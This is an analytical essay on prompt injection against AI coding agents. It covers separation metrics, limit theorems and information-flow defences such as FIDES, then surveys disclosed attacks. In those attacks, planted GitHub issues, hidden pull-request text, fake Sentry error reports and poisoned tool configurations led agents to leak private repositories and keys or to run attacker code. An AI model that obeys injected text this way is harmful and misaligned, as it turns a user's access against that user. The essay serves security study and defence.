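David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Coding agents could still be useful under this rule, even though a stranger has no right to edit Mira's code, because most open-source projects let strangers propose changes for the maintainer to review. An agent that has read a stranger's report could still propose changes, but it would lose its other privileges, including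 access to Mira's passwords and her other projects.

A related rule of thumb is that an agent is most dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can either send data out or change something that matters. To steal data by injection, an attacker needs something to steal, a way to reach the model and a way to get the data out, so removing any one of these prevents the theft. To do damage, the attacker needs only untrusted content and the power to change things, as in the green calendar example, which involved no secrets.

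The rule is easy to apply but crude, because it counts an agent's capabilities regardless of whether data can flow from one to another. It also excludes most coding agents in their most useful form. An agent that can read a repository containing passwords, look up an error on the web and publish a fix has the whole forbidden combination.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, gave the missing boundary a mathematical definition. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short unrelated request. The separation score is the average, over many such triples, of

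D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

where D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ. In the first term the probe is in the data, where the model should merely process it, and in the second it is in the instructions, where the model should carry it out. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would behave identically in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly, so the researchers built a practical version that checks whether a telltale word appears in the model's output. In one example, the task is to judge whether a passage is positive or negative, and the probe is the question of what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", would be unlikely to appear in a sentiment analysis unless the model had answered the question. The practical score is the share of cases in which the word doesn't appear when the probe is in the data, counting only cases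 in which it does appear when the probe is in the instructions.

They ran 9,160 such tests on nine models of the time. The averages below are for the seven open models. Usefulness is the share of probes the model carried out when it was supposed to.

| Remedy | Separation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| A better-worded prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| An automatically optimised prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
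| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Further training nearly closed the gap, but the models then ignored more of the requests they should have followed. GPT-4 was an exception to this trade-off. A better prompt raised its separation from 20.8% to 95.3% and also made it more useful, though GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped generate the test material. Larger models did not separate better than smaller ones.

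These models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The definition is still useful, but the score does not measure resistance to attack, because the probes were harmless and not designed to deceive. A model that judged the passage and then added the word for a group of crows may simply have been overly compliant.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tries to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model by giving every token two possible embeddings. The instruction embedding is the usual one, and the data embedding is the same vector after a fixed rotation. The software chooses between them based on where the text came from, so an attacker can't change the choice by writing a false label. On open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, this raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary models trained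 on the same material, with little loss of usefulness.

On a test with injections in code-related material, ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate from 15.3% to 8.8% without any training against attacks, but the model remained vulnerable. ASIDE marks the source of each token for the model, which still has to learn how to use that information. Someone must also decide in advance whether each text is instructions or data, which is awkward for an instruction file that came with a stranger's project.

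### Two limit theorems and their assumptions

Two results from 2026 set limits on what a defence can guarantee. Pant and colleagues consider a property they call semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if its decisions to refuse, call tools or write to memory depend only on what the untrusted text means, and not on how the text is worded or encoded. They argue that nothing inside the model can guarantee the property under three conditions:

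- Trusted and untrusted text go through the same embeddings and the same layers.
- The design includes no tamper-proof record of where each token came from that keeps the two kinds of text apart.
- The decisions about refusals, tools and memory come out of this shared computation.

One argument starts from the fact that untrusted text must influence the model's decisions if the agent is to use it at all. Suppose a classifier has to tell trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal representations. If both kinds of text are equally common, even the best possible classifier has an error rate of ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions don't overlap, so any overlap makes perfect classification impossible. The model must therefore rely on what it learned in training,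 which covered a finite number of wordings, while an attacker can express the same meaning in endlessly many ways.

Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect prevention is impossible in such models, but their argument supports only a weaker claim. They prove that the two kinds of text overlap in the raw embeddings, but they only assume it for the deeper layers, where the model forms its decisions. They support the assumption with measurements on one small model, using a statistical distance that can stay moderate even when the two groups are perfectly distinguishable. The last step of the argument also shows only that a model that behaves well in training could still fail elsewhere, not that a failure must exist.

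Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to injection. A model that turned Mira's calendar green whenever a stranger asked, in any wording and any language, would meet the definition because its decisions would depend only on the meaning of the text, but it would be completely open to attack. The theorem still supports a more modest but still important conclusion, that training alone can't provide a guarantee. Pant and colleagues exclude several designs from their result, including separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text and outside programs that decide which tool calls to allow.

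In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study a different defence, a filter that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. They prove that such a filter cannot simultaneously be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every result safe. They checked the proof by computer.

Suppose each prompt has a danger score that varies smoothly, and a prompt is safe if its score is below some threshold. Take a series of safe prompts that get closer and closer to a prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold. That last prompt is unsafe, because its score isn't below the threshold. The filter leaves every prompt in the series unchanged, and because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must leave the unsafe prompt unchanged too.

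This basic result is less alarming than it sounds, because a prompt exactly on the threshold may be barely worse than a safe one. To show that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts gets through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that the danger score rises steeply enough near the threshold. Their theorem doesn't cover training, changes to the model's design, checks on its output or human review. It also doesn't cover a detector that blocks suspicious text, because blocking is an abrupt change rather than a continuous one.

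### Designs that do not rely on the model's judgement

Neither theorem rules out controls outside the model, and several research groups have designed agents around such controls. The simplest approach is the plan-then-execute pattern. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes it as having the agent write its entire plan before it reads any outside data. If a user asks an agent to copy this week's bug reports into a spreadsheet, the plan has two steps, fetching and copying, and nothing in the reports can add a third. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) includes a version in which the plan is a short program.

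Many tasks require a model to understand outside text as well as move it around. For these, designers use two models. The first plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The planner refers to the quarantined model's answer by name, like a variable in a program, without reading it. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), two of the best-known secure designs, CaMeL (Google and ETH Zurich) and FIDES (Microsoft), work this way.

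Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES in detail. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines data from several sources, the result is untrusted if any of the sources was, and only people with permission to read all of them may read it. One of their examples is a request to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service:

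1. The request enters the planner's context as trusted text, and the planner asks for the emails.
2. The email tool returns them with the label "untrusted". Adding them to the context would make the whole context untrusted, so FIDES stores them in a variable and gives the planner only its name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of that variable. The quarantined model writes one, and FIDES stores it in a second variable, which is also untrusted.
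4. The planner asks to send the second variable to the colleague. FIDES fills in the text and checks the request against its policies. The decision to send and the choice of recipient must come from trusted text, and the recipient must have permission to read the emails.
5. FIDES sends the message if it passes these checks, and otherwise stops.

An email that tells the agent to forward the mailbox to an outsider can still influence the quarantined model, so the colleague may receive a strange or misleading summary. But the quarantined model can't call tools, and the email can't affect who receives the summary.

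Sometimes the planner needs information from untrusted text to choose its next step. FIDES can then restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, so an attacker can influence only one bit. A policy may allow that risk. If the planner instead reads the full text, its context becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks sensitive actions from then on.

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that private data can't pass directly into a place where the policy forbids it, whatever the model does. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the private data, and the guarantee doesn't cover clues from timing either. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter property that would rule out such inferences, because it would essentially forbid the agent to send anything to a public place after reading anything private. They also assume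 that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the guarantee doesn't cover tool poisoning through descriptions.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted injections. When neither agent had to obey a policy, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent because of its extra machinery. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16% more using o1. This reversal makes sense if the basic agent had to obey the same policies, because it reads everything into its context and the policies would soon block its actions.

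### What a guarantee would mean for a coding agent

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines a security guarantee for agents whose job includes giving out private information. For example, an assistant that replies to meeting requests has to tell outsiders when its user is free. So the paper compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can use it to tell apart only secrets that they could also tell apart using the reference agent.

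By this standard, Dongol proves that one simple measure is enough. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently removes every tool that an injected instruction could call. The removal can't wait, because if the agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret before losing its ability to send messages, an injected instruction can act before the removal. The proof, again checked by computer, holds for any plan. It assumes that each injected instruction causes a single tool call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys injected instructions.

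Dongol acknowledges that a task that requires sending a reply after reading an email becomes impossible if the agent has lost the tool for sending. An agent that isn't allowed to do anything also counts as perfectly secure under this definition, so a designer has to check separately that the agent can still complete its tasks. The definition can also permit serious leaks. If the normal task lets an outsider test one guess at a password, the agent still counts as secure when an injection makes it reveal the whole password, because the outsider could already have distinguished any two passwords by choosing the right guess.

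Coding agents fit these designs badly. Dongol's theorem applies only to agents that complete their plan before reading anything untrusted. It excludes agents in which the model chooses every call, and Codex and Claude Code normally choose each step after reading the result of the last one. The theorem also concerns only leaks, so it does not cover cases without one, such as the green calendar.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed series of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contains. Copying bug reports into a spreadsheet can be data-independent, but fixing a bug is not, because the agent can't know which file to edit until it has read the report and searched the code. If the bug is in how the program handles leap days, a yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model won't give the agent enough information to fix it.

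A designer could let the quarantined model write the whole repair. The plan would fetch the report, have the quarantined model draft a change, and submit the draft to Mira for review. This would keep Mira's passwords and other projects out of reach, but the draft would still be untrusted and could contain the stranger's colour request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* gives the same warning about drafted emails, which an attacker may have tampered with even though the planner never read them. Running the project's tests on the draft would also execute code that a stranger had influenced, so the protection would depend on the sandbox as well.

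*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) relaxes the fixed plan so that the agent can complete more tasks. The system builds a graph of the tool calls it expects and where each input should come from. Calls that match the graph run automatically. If a call departs from the graph, or the system can't determine whether it matches, a second stage that relies mainly on a language model's assessment approves it, blocks it or asks the user. On AgentDojo, SIEVE completed 87.6% of tasks when no attack was present, and 0.34% of attacks succeeded. The trade-off may be worthwhile, but it gives up the guarantee of a fixed plan because a model again judges the difficult cases.

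Liang and colleagues' main example shows why the difficult cases are hard to avoid. A user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the document with the genuine account number also contains a request for a "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same permitted tool and take their details from the same document, so rules that consider only the tool and the source can't distinguish them. Mira's agent has the same problem, since the leap-day fix and the colour change come from one bug report and use one editing tool.

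### Whether architecture or training can settle the problem

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the strongest case for using a system's architecture to separate instructions from data. It argues that agent software should assume the model may be hostile, as operating systems do with the programs they run. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that leave the separation to the model. Experience so far supports this, since attackers in earlier machine learning research repeatedly defeated models trained to resist them. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to each defence got past twelve recent defences.

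The same researchers admit that writing the rules is an unsolved problem. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's user states the task in ordinary language, and the task may change halfway through. Software can enforce a policy perfectly and still do the wrong thing if the policy doesn't match what the user meant. Mira would have needed a rule that allowed edits for leap days and forbade edits for colour, and she had no reason to think of colour beforehand.

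This is the best argument for training. A model that understands what Mira delegated can leave the colour alone without a rule about colours. People who rely on training and layered defences need only a failure rate low enough for the work in question, not a guarantee. Pant and colleagues favour architecture, but their comparison of prompt injection with buffer overflows partly supports this view. In a buffer overflow, an old class of attack, data overwrites part of a program's memory and the computer runs it as code. No single measure stopped those attacks, but over about three decades a combination of partial defences made them much harder to carry out.

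Layering defences helps only if they fail on different attacks. Chu divides an agent into seven layers, such as memory and tool execution, and offers a theorem that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. The result follows almost directly from the definition of "confined", but it is a useful warning against judging security by the number of defences, since three filters on incoming messages will do nothing about a false note already in the agent's memory.

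The argument for architectural defences is stronger than the argument for relying on the model's judgement when someone can state in advance what must never happen, such as a password leaving the company. Nobody has found a rule that could replace judgement about the contents of a bug fix, so the outcome there depends on how well the model and the reviewer judge it.

None of these theorems can show how often attacks succeed. Pant and colleagues' theorem applies equally to a model that follows one in ten planted instructions and to one that follows one in ten billion. When they tried five attacks on two small models that meet the theorem's conditions, both models refused every time.

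A low attack success rate does not by itself make an agent safe, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after a hundred attempts and about 63% after a thousand. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a defender may notice them. An attacker can make a great many attempts if an agent reads every new report on a bug tracker where anyone can post.

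## Vulnerabilities that researchers have shown in working products

Security researchers test individual products that developers use at work to see whether a stranger could steer them, a question the theorems leave open. They build an attack, try it on test accounts or sometimes on other people's systems, usually tell the vendor in private, and then publish. Many of the flaws they find receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue so that vendors and users can refer to it by the same name.

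Since May 2025, researchers have published dozens of flaws in coding agents and the services connected to them. In several cases, an attacker with no more access than the stranger who wrote to Mira's tracker got the agent to give away private files or run the attacker's program, rather than change a colour.

### Bug reports and code reviews

In May 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, used a public bug report to get at a developer's private files. Its report, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), describes a user who has one public repository and several private ones, and who has connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop app to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers put their instructions in an issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or request), which anyone can open on a public repository. When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, the agent read the planted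 one, fetched information from the private repositories and published it on the public one in a pull request (a proposed change). The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

The attacker did not have permission to open the private repositories, but the agent could open them because it used the user's login. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the user must have either approved the calls that fetched and published the data or turned confirmation off. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers accept that a developer who checks each action can avoid the attack, but they suspect that many choose "always allow". Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which gives this suspicion some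 support, although most of those prompts were presumably for harmless actions.

Invariant Labs does not blame GitHub's code. The server returned a real issue from the tracker and carried out requests that the user's login permitted, so GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. The company recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and suggested a rule, enforceable with its own software, that confines each session to one repository. That rule would have stopped this leak but would not have helped Mira, whose green calendar involved only one repository. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, the developer akhilesharora found no CVE entry and no response from GitHub, and notes that a user's report reproducing the attack in August 2025 went stale without an official reply.

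The demonstration was a single successful run on a demo account, using Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic has long since replaced. One run can't show how often the attack would fail, but it did show that an outsider could get private data out of an account while every conventional program involved worked as designed.

A year later, other researchers found much the same route in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that the attacker needed access to only one project in an organisation. The attacker opened a pull request in that project, with instructions in the description that did not appear on a human reviewer's screen. When a developer asked an agent to review the pull request, Microsoft's MCP server gave the agent the full description. The agent then accessed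 a pipeline, an automated job for building and testing software, in a second project that the attacker could not access. It also retrieved confidential pages from the second project's wiki and posted them on the attacker's pull request. The activity looked authorised because the developer had permission to do all of this.

A careful reader could have noticed the planted request in the GitHub issue, but the Azure reviewer would have seen no sign of the attack. If a team started its reviews automatically, no one would have been watching when the review ran.

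Microsoft's server already had a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can more easily tell it from instructions. The tools that return wiki pages and pipeline results applied it, but the tool that returns pull request descriptions did not. That gap mattered because people use pull requests to offer work to projects that someone else controls. Microsoft could close it by applying spotlighting to that tool too, though the researchers expected this to make such attacks harder but not impossible. Underhill reports that Microsoft acknowledged the finding, assessed it and gave it a priority, but mentions no completed repair as of 22 July 2026.

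### Error reports sent to Sentry

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. A website that uses it contains a public key that lets visitors' browsers send error reports to Sentry. The key permits only writing, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. But anyone with the key can also report an error that never happened.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers sent Sentry false error reports containing a false remedy, which an agent could not distinguish from Sentry's own guidance. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the reports through Sentry's MCP server and, with the developer's permissions, ran a program the researchers had chosen. Such a program could have reached cloud keys, GitHub logins and the addresses of private repositories.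 According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the program was Tenet's own validation code. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* adds that agents ran it even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data.

Press coverage repeated three of Tenet's figures, and all three are easy to misread.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
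| 2,388 organisations | Those with a public key that would accept a planted report | How many of them let a coding agent read Sentry at all |
| More than 100 | Agents that acted on a planted report (some accounts say targets or organisations) | How many planted reports had no effect |
| 85% | Successful attacks in controlled tests | How many attempts Tenet made, and against which agents |

Infosecurity Magazine reports the 85% as a result across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, whereas Forkast reports it for Claude Code alone. Combining the figures doesn't show what the 85% measures. If it comes from the same trials in which more than 100 agents acted, Tenet made at least about 118 attempts. If Tenet sent a false report to all 2,388 organisations, 100 successes would be a little over 4%. That rate would be lower than 85% mostly because many organisations have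 no agent reading their errors, which matters to an attacker choosing targets or a company estimating its risk.

Tenet's evidence is still better in one respect than a demonstration on a test account, because nobody had set up the agents involved to make the attack easy. Tenet reports that agents ran its code at outside organisations, from independent developers to a technology company that Forkast values at $250 billion.

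The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026, six days before publishing. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix it at the root, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text, which will stop exact copies of Tenet's test. Sentry's reply is public through Tenet's account, so the company's full reasoning may be better than the quoted phrase suggests.

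Sentry has a reasonable argument that its platform cannot defend against the attack. Its purpose is to accept error reports from strangers' browsers, and it can't ask each person for a password. A genuine report may also contain almost any text. Forkast concedes that Sentry may be right, and notes that the finding received no CVE number. A service like Sentry can still mark its text as outside material, as Microsoft did for wiki pages, though this would only lower the risk.

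Sentry describes its MCP service as designed primarily for "human-in-the-loop coding agents", meaning agents that a person supervises. If the developer reads each command before it runs, the attack works only if the developer also mistakenly approves the harmful one. In Codex, where the network is off by default, a program could probably send stolen keys to an outside server only if someone approved the connection or had already loosened the settings. An 85% success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which approvals and sandboxes were in force.

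Tenet, which sells a runtime security product, concludes that the agent's runtime is the only place left to catch the attack. OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026), an entry dated eight days after Tenet's post, records that the company raised $6 million to launch a system that predicts and blocks harmful actions by agents. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt that the agents ran the code, but it is a reason to discount the word "only", since a sandbox that cut off the network would also have prevented the theft.

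Other kinds of log can carry the same attack. A web application firewall blocks hostile requests to a website and records them. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) describes an attack, named GhostJacking by its discoverers, in which an agent later reviews the blocked traffic and acts on the attacker's text in the record. The text then reaches an agent with more power than the website the firewall was protecting. Adversa, itself a security company, reports a 90% success rate against Claude Code in a configuration that "the vendor itself recommends". Like Tenet's 85%, this figure applies to one configuration and doesn't measure how many companies use it or ask an agent to read their firewall logs.

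### Agents that start work on their own

In the cases so far, a developer had usually asked the agent for something. Many projects also run coding agents in automated GitHub workflows, where a new issue or comment can start the agent. These workflows often hold the credentials a project uses to test and publish its software, so the permissions at risk belong to the project rather than to one developer.

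In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan disclosed attacks delivered through pull request titles, issue text and comments. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* reports that the attacks affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The agents read this text in their normal work, and an attacker could use it to make them reveal keys and access tokens where the attacker could read them.

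The security company Novee presented a similar finding at the Black Hat conference in August. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that one issue from an untrusted person could compromise coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories under default configurations. According to Adversa AI, all three attacks let the attacker run code.

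This finding is harder to dismiss than Invariant Labs' 2025 GitHub demonstration because the attack works on the vendor's own repository, with the default configuration it publishes for others to copy. A vendor can answer Invariant Labs that the user should have read the confirmation prompts, but in this workflow nobody is present to read one. GitHub's write-access rule for Copilot cloud agent would keep a stranger's issue from starting that agent, unless a maintainer assigned the issue to it.

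Direct messages can carry an attack in the same way. The Next Web mentions a separate test in which someone phished an AI email agent into leaking keys for Amazon's cloud service. A coding agent connected to a mailbox would read the same kind of text and usually have more power to act on it than an email agent. The article also warns about support tickets but doesn't describe a case.

### Repositories and the editors that open them

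An integrated development environment (IDE) is an editor in which programmers write, run and test code, and many IDEs now include an AI agent. In December 2025, after six months of work, the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 flaws in such products under the name IDEsaster. The affected products include Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro.dev, GitHub Copilot, Zed.dev, Roo Code, Junie and Cline (The Hacker News, 2025).

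The attacks combine an injection with a legitimate feature of the editor. The developer opens a project and asks the agent for help. The agent reads hostile text in the project, for example in its documentation, and follows the instructions with one of its ordinary tools, for instance by changing a file. A feature of the editor then responds to the change by sending private data out or running a program with the developer's permissions. BeyondMachines says this class of vulnerabilities affects virtually all AI-powered IDEs.

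An editor feature that acts on the contents of a project file is safe enough while only the developer changes such files, and editing files is what the developer installs an agent to do. The combination becomes dangerous when the agent is added to an editor whose features predate it. Resilient Cyber traces this class of vulnerability to the base layer that the products share, which would explain how one chain of steps could work in several of them.

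Vendors treated most of these findings as flaws in their own products. Marzouk's disclosures received 24 CVE numbers, and BeyondMachines reports advisories from major vendors, including Amazon Web Services. These findings were received very differently from Tenet's, probably because an editor's maker has something definite to change. It can release a version that asks before acting on a file the agent has altered. The fixes are specific to each product, so developers have to check the advisory for the one they use.

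Marzouk told The Hacker News that the most surprising result was that universal attack chains affected "each and every AI IDE tested", which BeyondMachines puts at more than ten leading products. A product falls under that description if it had at least one flaw, however rarely an attack on it works. Marzouk's position also differs from Tenet's. Resilient Cyber reports that Marzouk now works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and therefore one of the affected products, and previously worked for Israeli military intelligence and the spyware maker NSO Group.

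A later vulnerability in Cursor, CVE-2026-26268, involved a rules file, Cursor's name for an instruction file. According to Claw Times, researchers at Novee found that a repository could be set up to run code during the agent's routine work, and that the rules file could lead the agent to trigger it. The developer only had to copy the repository and let the agent work on it, and saw no warning. The attack relied on the model following the rules file and on a weakness in how the editor handled the repository, so it would have failed if the model had ignored the file or the editor had been fixed.

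A repository can also lead an agent to malicious code without containing any. Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, demonstrated this with Claude Code on 25 June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* reports that the repository held setup notes but no malicious instructions or code. Scanning it beforehand would therefore have found nothing to flag. The user asked Claude Code to get the project running. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that routine setup steps led the agent to fetch and run a program stored elsewhere, which gave the researchers remote control of the developer's machine.

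It is debatable whether 0DIN's demonstration was a prompt injection. SecurityWeek refers both to hidden indirect prompts and to the absence of malicious instructions, and both descriptions are defensible. The project's notes steered the agent towards harm, but they read like those of many honest projects, and the user had asked the agent to install the project. A person who followed the same steps by hand could have ended up with the same program on their machine. The agent makes this more likely mainly because it works through the steps quickly and the user, who might have become suspicious partway through, isn't watching.

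### Documentation written for agents

In August 2026 researchers reported an attack that needs no false text. Many companies now publish documentation files for AI agents to read. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that some of these files pointed to software packages whose names nobody had registered. The researchers registered one of these names, and within an hour a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company had contacted their server.

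The researchers' package recorded the chain of programs that had started each installation. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent appeared in these records. The records are better evidence than a server connection alone, because automated scanners also download new packages and could otherwise inflate the count. They don't show whether a developer approved the installation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research had not responded to requests for comment by publication.

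In this case the documentation was genuine and came from a company the developer had reason to trust. Nobody had planted an instruction in it, and an attacker would control only the package it referred to. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them", and that the humans supervising them don't either. Training a model to refuse instructions from strangers would not help here, because the instruction comes from the vendor. The publisher of the documentation can completely fix its own part by correcting the reference or registering the package name itself.

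### Tools that change after approval

Microsoft illustrates a poisoned tool description with a hypothetical weather tool rather than a finding in a named product. The tool's description contains a hidden instruction for the model to send the user's private conversations to an outside server.

CVE-2025-54136, nicknamed MCPoison, is a vulnerability in Cursor that involves tampering with a tool's setup. AI Productivity describes an attacker who can write to a team's shared repository. The attacker adds a harmless-looking configuration for an MCP tool, then later changes it to run commands on every team member's machine with that member's privileges. Inspecting the first version would not have protected a team member against the second.

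The attack deceives the people on the team, and it can work even if the model never reads any hostile text. In MITRE's scheme, this matches the form of tool poisoning in which the attacker tampers with the tool's implementation. Cursor's maker can address it in ordinary code by asking for approval again whenever a configuration changes.

A flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54135, allowed a prompt injection to alter the agent's tools. Malicious content misled the model into rewriting the agent's own MCP configuration, which let the agent run commands with the developer's full privileges.

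### Flaws that need no deception

Some of the most serious flaws in coding agents are unrelated to how the model interprets its input. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes one such flaw, Plugin4Shell, which the company AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. It affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

Some AI coding agents can install plugins from a marketplace. The marketplace records an identifier for the exact version of a plugin that reviewers saw, so that nobody can swap in different code after the review. Four of them requested the version with that identifier but never checked that the code they received matched it. An attacker could therefore run unreviewed code on a developer's machine without any action by the developer.

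Plugin4Shell was a missing check in conventional software, so even a model that could never be fooled by planted text would have been just as exposed. Programmers can add the check and test that it works, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a model will never again follow instructions planted in a bug report. Lists of "AI agent vulnerabilities" often include both kinds of flaw, but flaws like Plugin4Shell should not count in an assessment of how dangerous injection is. The same applies to CVE-2025-59944, an error in how Cursor compared the names of protected files, which its maker fixed in version 1.7.

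Other findings fall between the two. Microsoft (2026) reported a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, its open-source interface for prototyping agents. If a browsing agent opened a malicious web page, the page could reach an MCP connection on the same machine and start programs there. Many developer tools trust connections from the same machine. The agent's main role in the attack was to open the page in a browser on that machine, which gave the page this trusted access. A useful test for any such report is whether the attack would still work if the model never followed planted text. The Azure DevOps attack would fail, the Plugin4Shell attack would still work, and the result for AutoGen Studio depends mostly on how the agent came to visit the page.

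### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

The CVE catalogue works best for a flaw in one product that one vendor can patch. Marzouk's findings were of this kind, and most received CVE numbers. The GitHub and Sentry findings did not fit this pattern and received none, although both let an outsider misuse a developer's access. Counting CVE entries would therefore understate the number of flaws that no single company can fix, which are also likely to remain exploitable the longest.

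The number of disclosures is a poor guide to frequency for other reasons too. A researcher who tries ten routes and succeeds with one will publish only that one. The success applies to a particular version of the agent, with a particular model and settings, and vendors change all of these often. Many authors also have something to sell. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, is instead arguing for a policy. Its *Exploit Brief* demonstrates its own attack on Claude Code as part of a warning against deploying defensive AI in safety-critical infrastructure without considering the risks. This adds some evidence that the security industry didn't invent the problem. Anyone with the same version and settings can repeat a demonstration, which protects against exaggeration better than the author's neutrality does.

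A more substantial objection from vendors is that some of these findings assume the user has already trusted the source. Security engineers don't normally call it a flaw in a computer when its owner runs a stranger's harmful program. A developer who downloads an unknown project and tells an agent to install it has arguably made the same decision. On this view, the agent's maker should clearly ask the user whether to trust the project, and the user is responsible for the rest. BeyondMachines' advice to use AI coding assistants only with trusted repositories divides responsibility in roughly the same way.

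The objection is strongest against 0DIN's demonstration, where the user asked the agent to set up an unfamiliar project and it did. It also applies in part to MCPoison, because the attacker already had permission to write to the team's repository. But permission to edit shared files is much narrower than permission to run any program on every colleague's machine, and MCPoison's CVE number suggests that the objection was not accepted.

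It is much weaker where strangers can write through a service that the developer trusts. A developer who connects an agent to Sentry trusts Sentry to deliver error reports faithfully, which it did, but doesn't necessarily trust everyone who can send one. Mira likewise trusts her bug tracker to show her what people wrote, including people who are wrong or want something she doesn't.

The objection fails completely in the Azure DevOps case, where the developer had asked the agent to review a pull request. People review pull requests to decide whether to accept them, so an agent that is safe to use only on material the developer already trusts cannot safely review them.

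## Controlled tests of how often agents obey injected text

A single successful demonstration shows that an attack is possible. To estimate how often attacks work, researchers repeat them under fixed conditions and count both successes and failures. Several teams have now done this with coding agents. Reported rates for a single model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, range from about 1% to almost 96%, so none of these figures can be interpreted without knowing what the test counted.

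### How researchers build a test

Mira's bug report would make a reasonable test case. The harmless task is the one she gave the agent, fixing the leap-day fault. The researchers mark where in the report the attacker's text will go and choose an action the agent must not take, here changing the default colour. They also need a judge to decide after each run whether the agent took that action, which in this case could be a short program that checks the colour in the project's files.

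Small mistakes in a test case can distort the result. Suppose a report contains injected text asking the agent to turn a calendar green. If the calendar was already green, the judge would record a successful attack even when the agent ignored the request. If the agent had no reason to open the report, every run would look like a refusal, although the agent never saw the request. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) screens its test cases for both errors.

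Controlled tests also record whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that does nothing will never obey an attacker. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark run on 19 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the attacker in only 8.4% of runs, one of the better results. But its task completion rate fell from 75.0% without an attack to 52.6% with one. That drop of 22.4 percentage points is more than twice 8.4, so most of it must have come from runs in which the attack failed.

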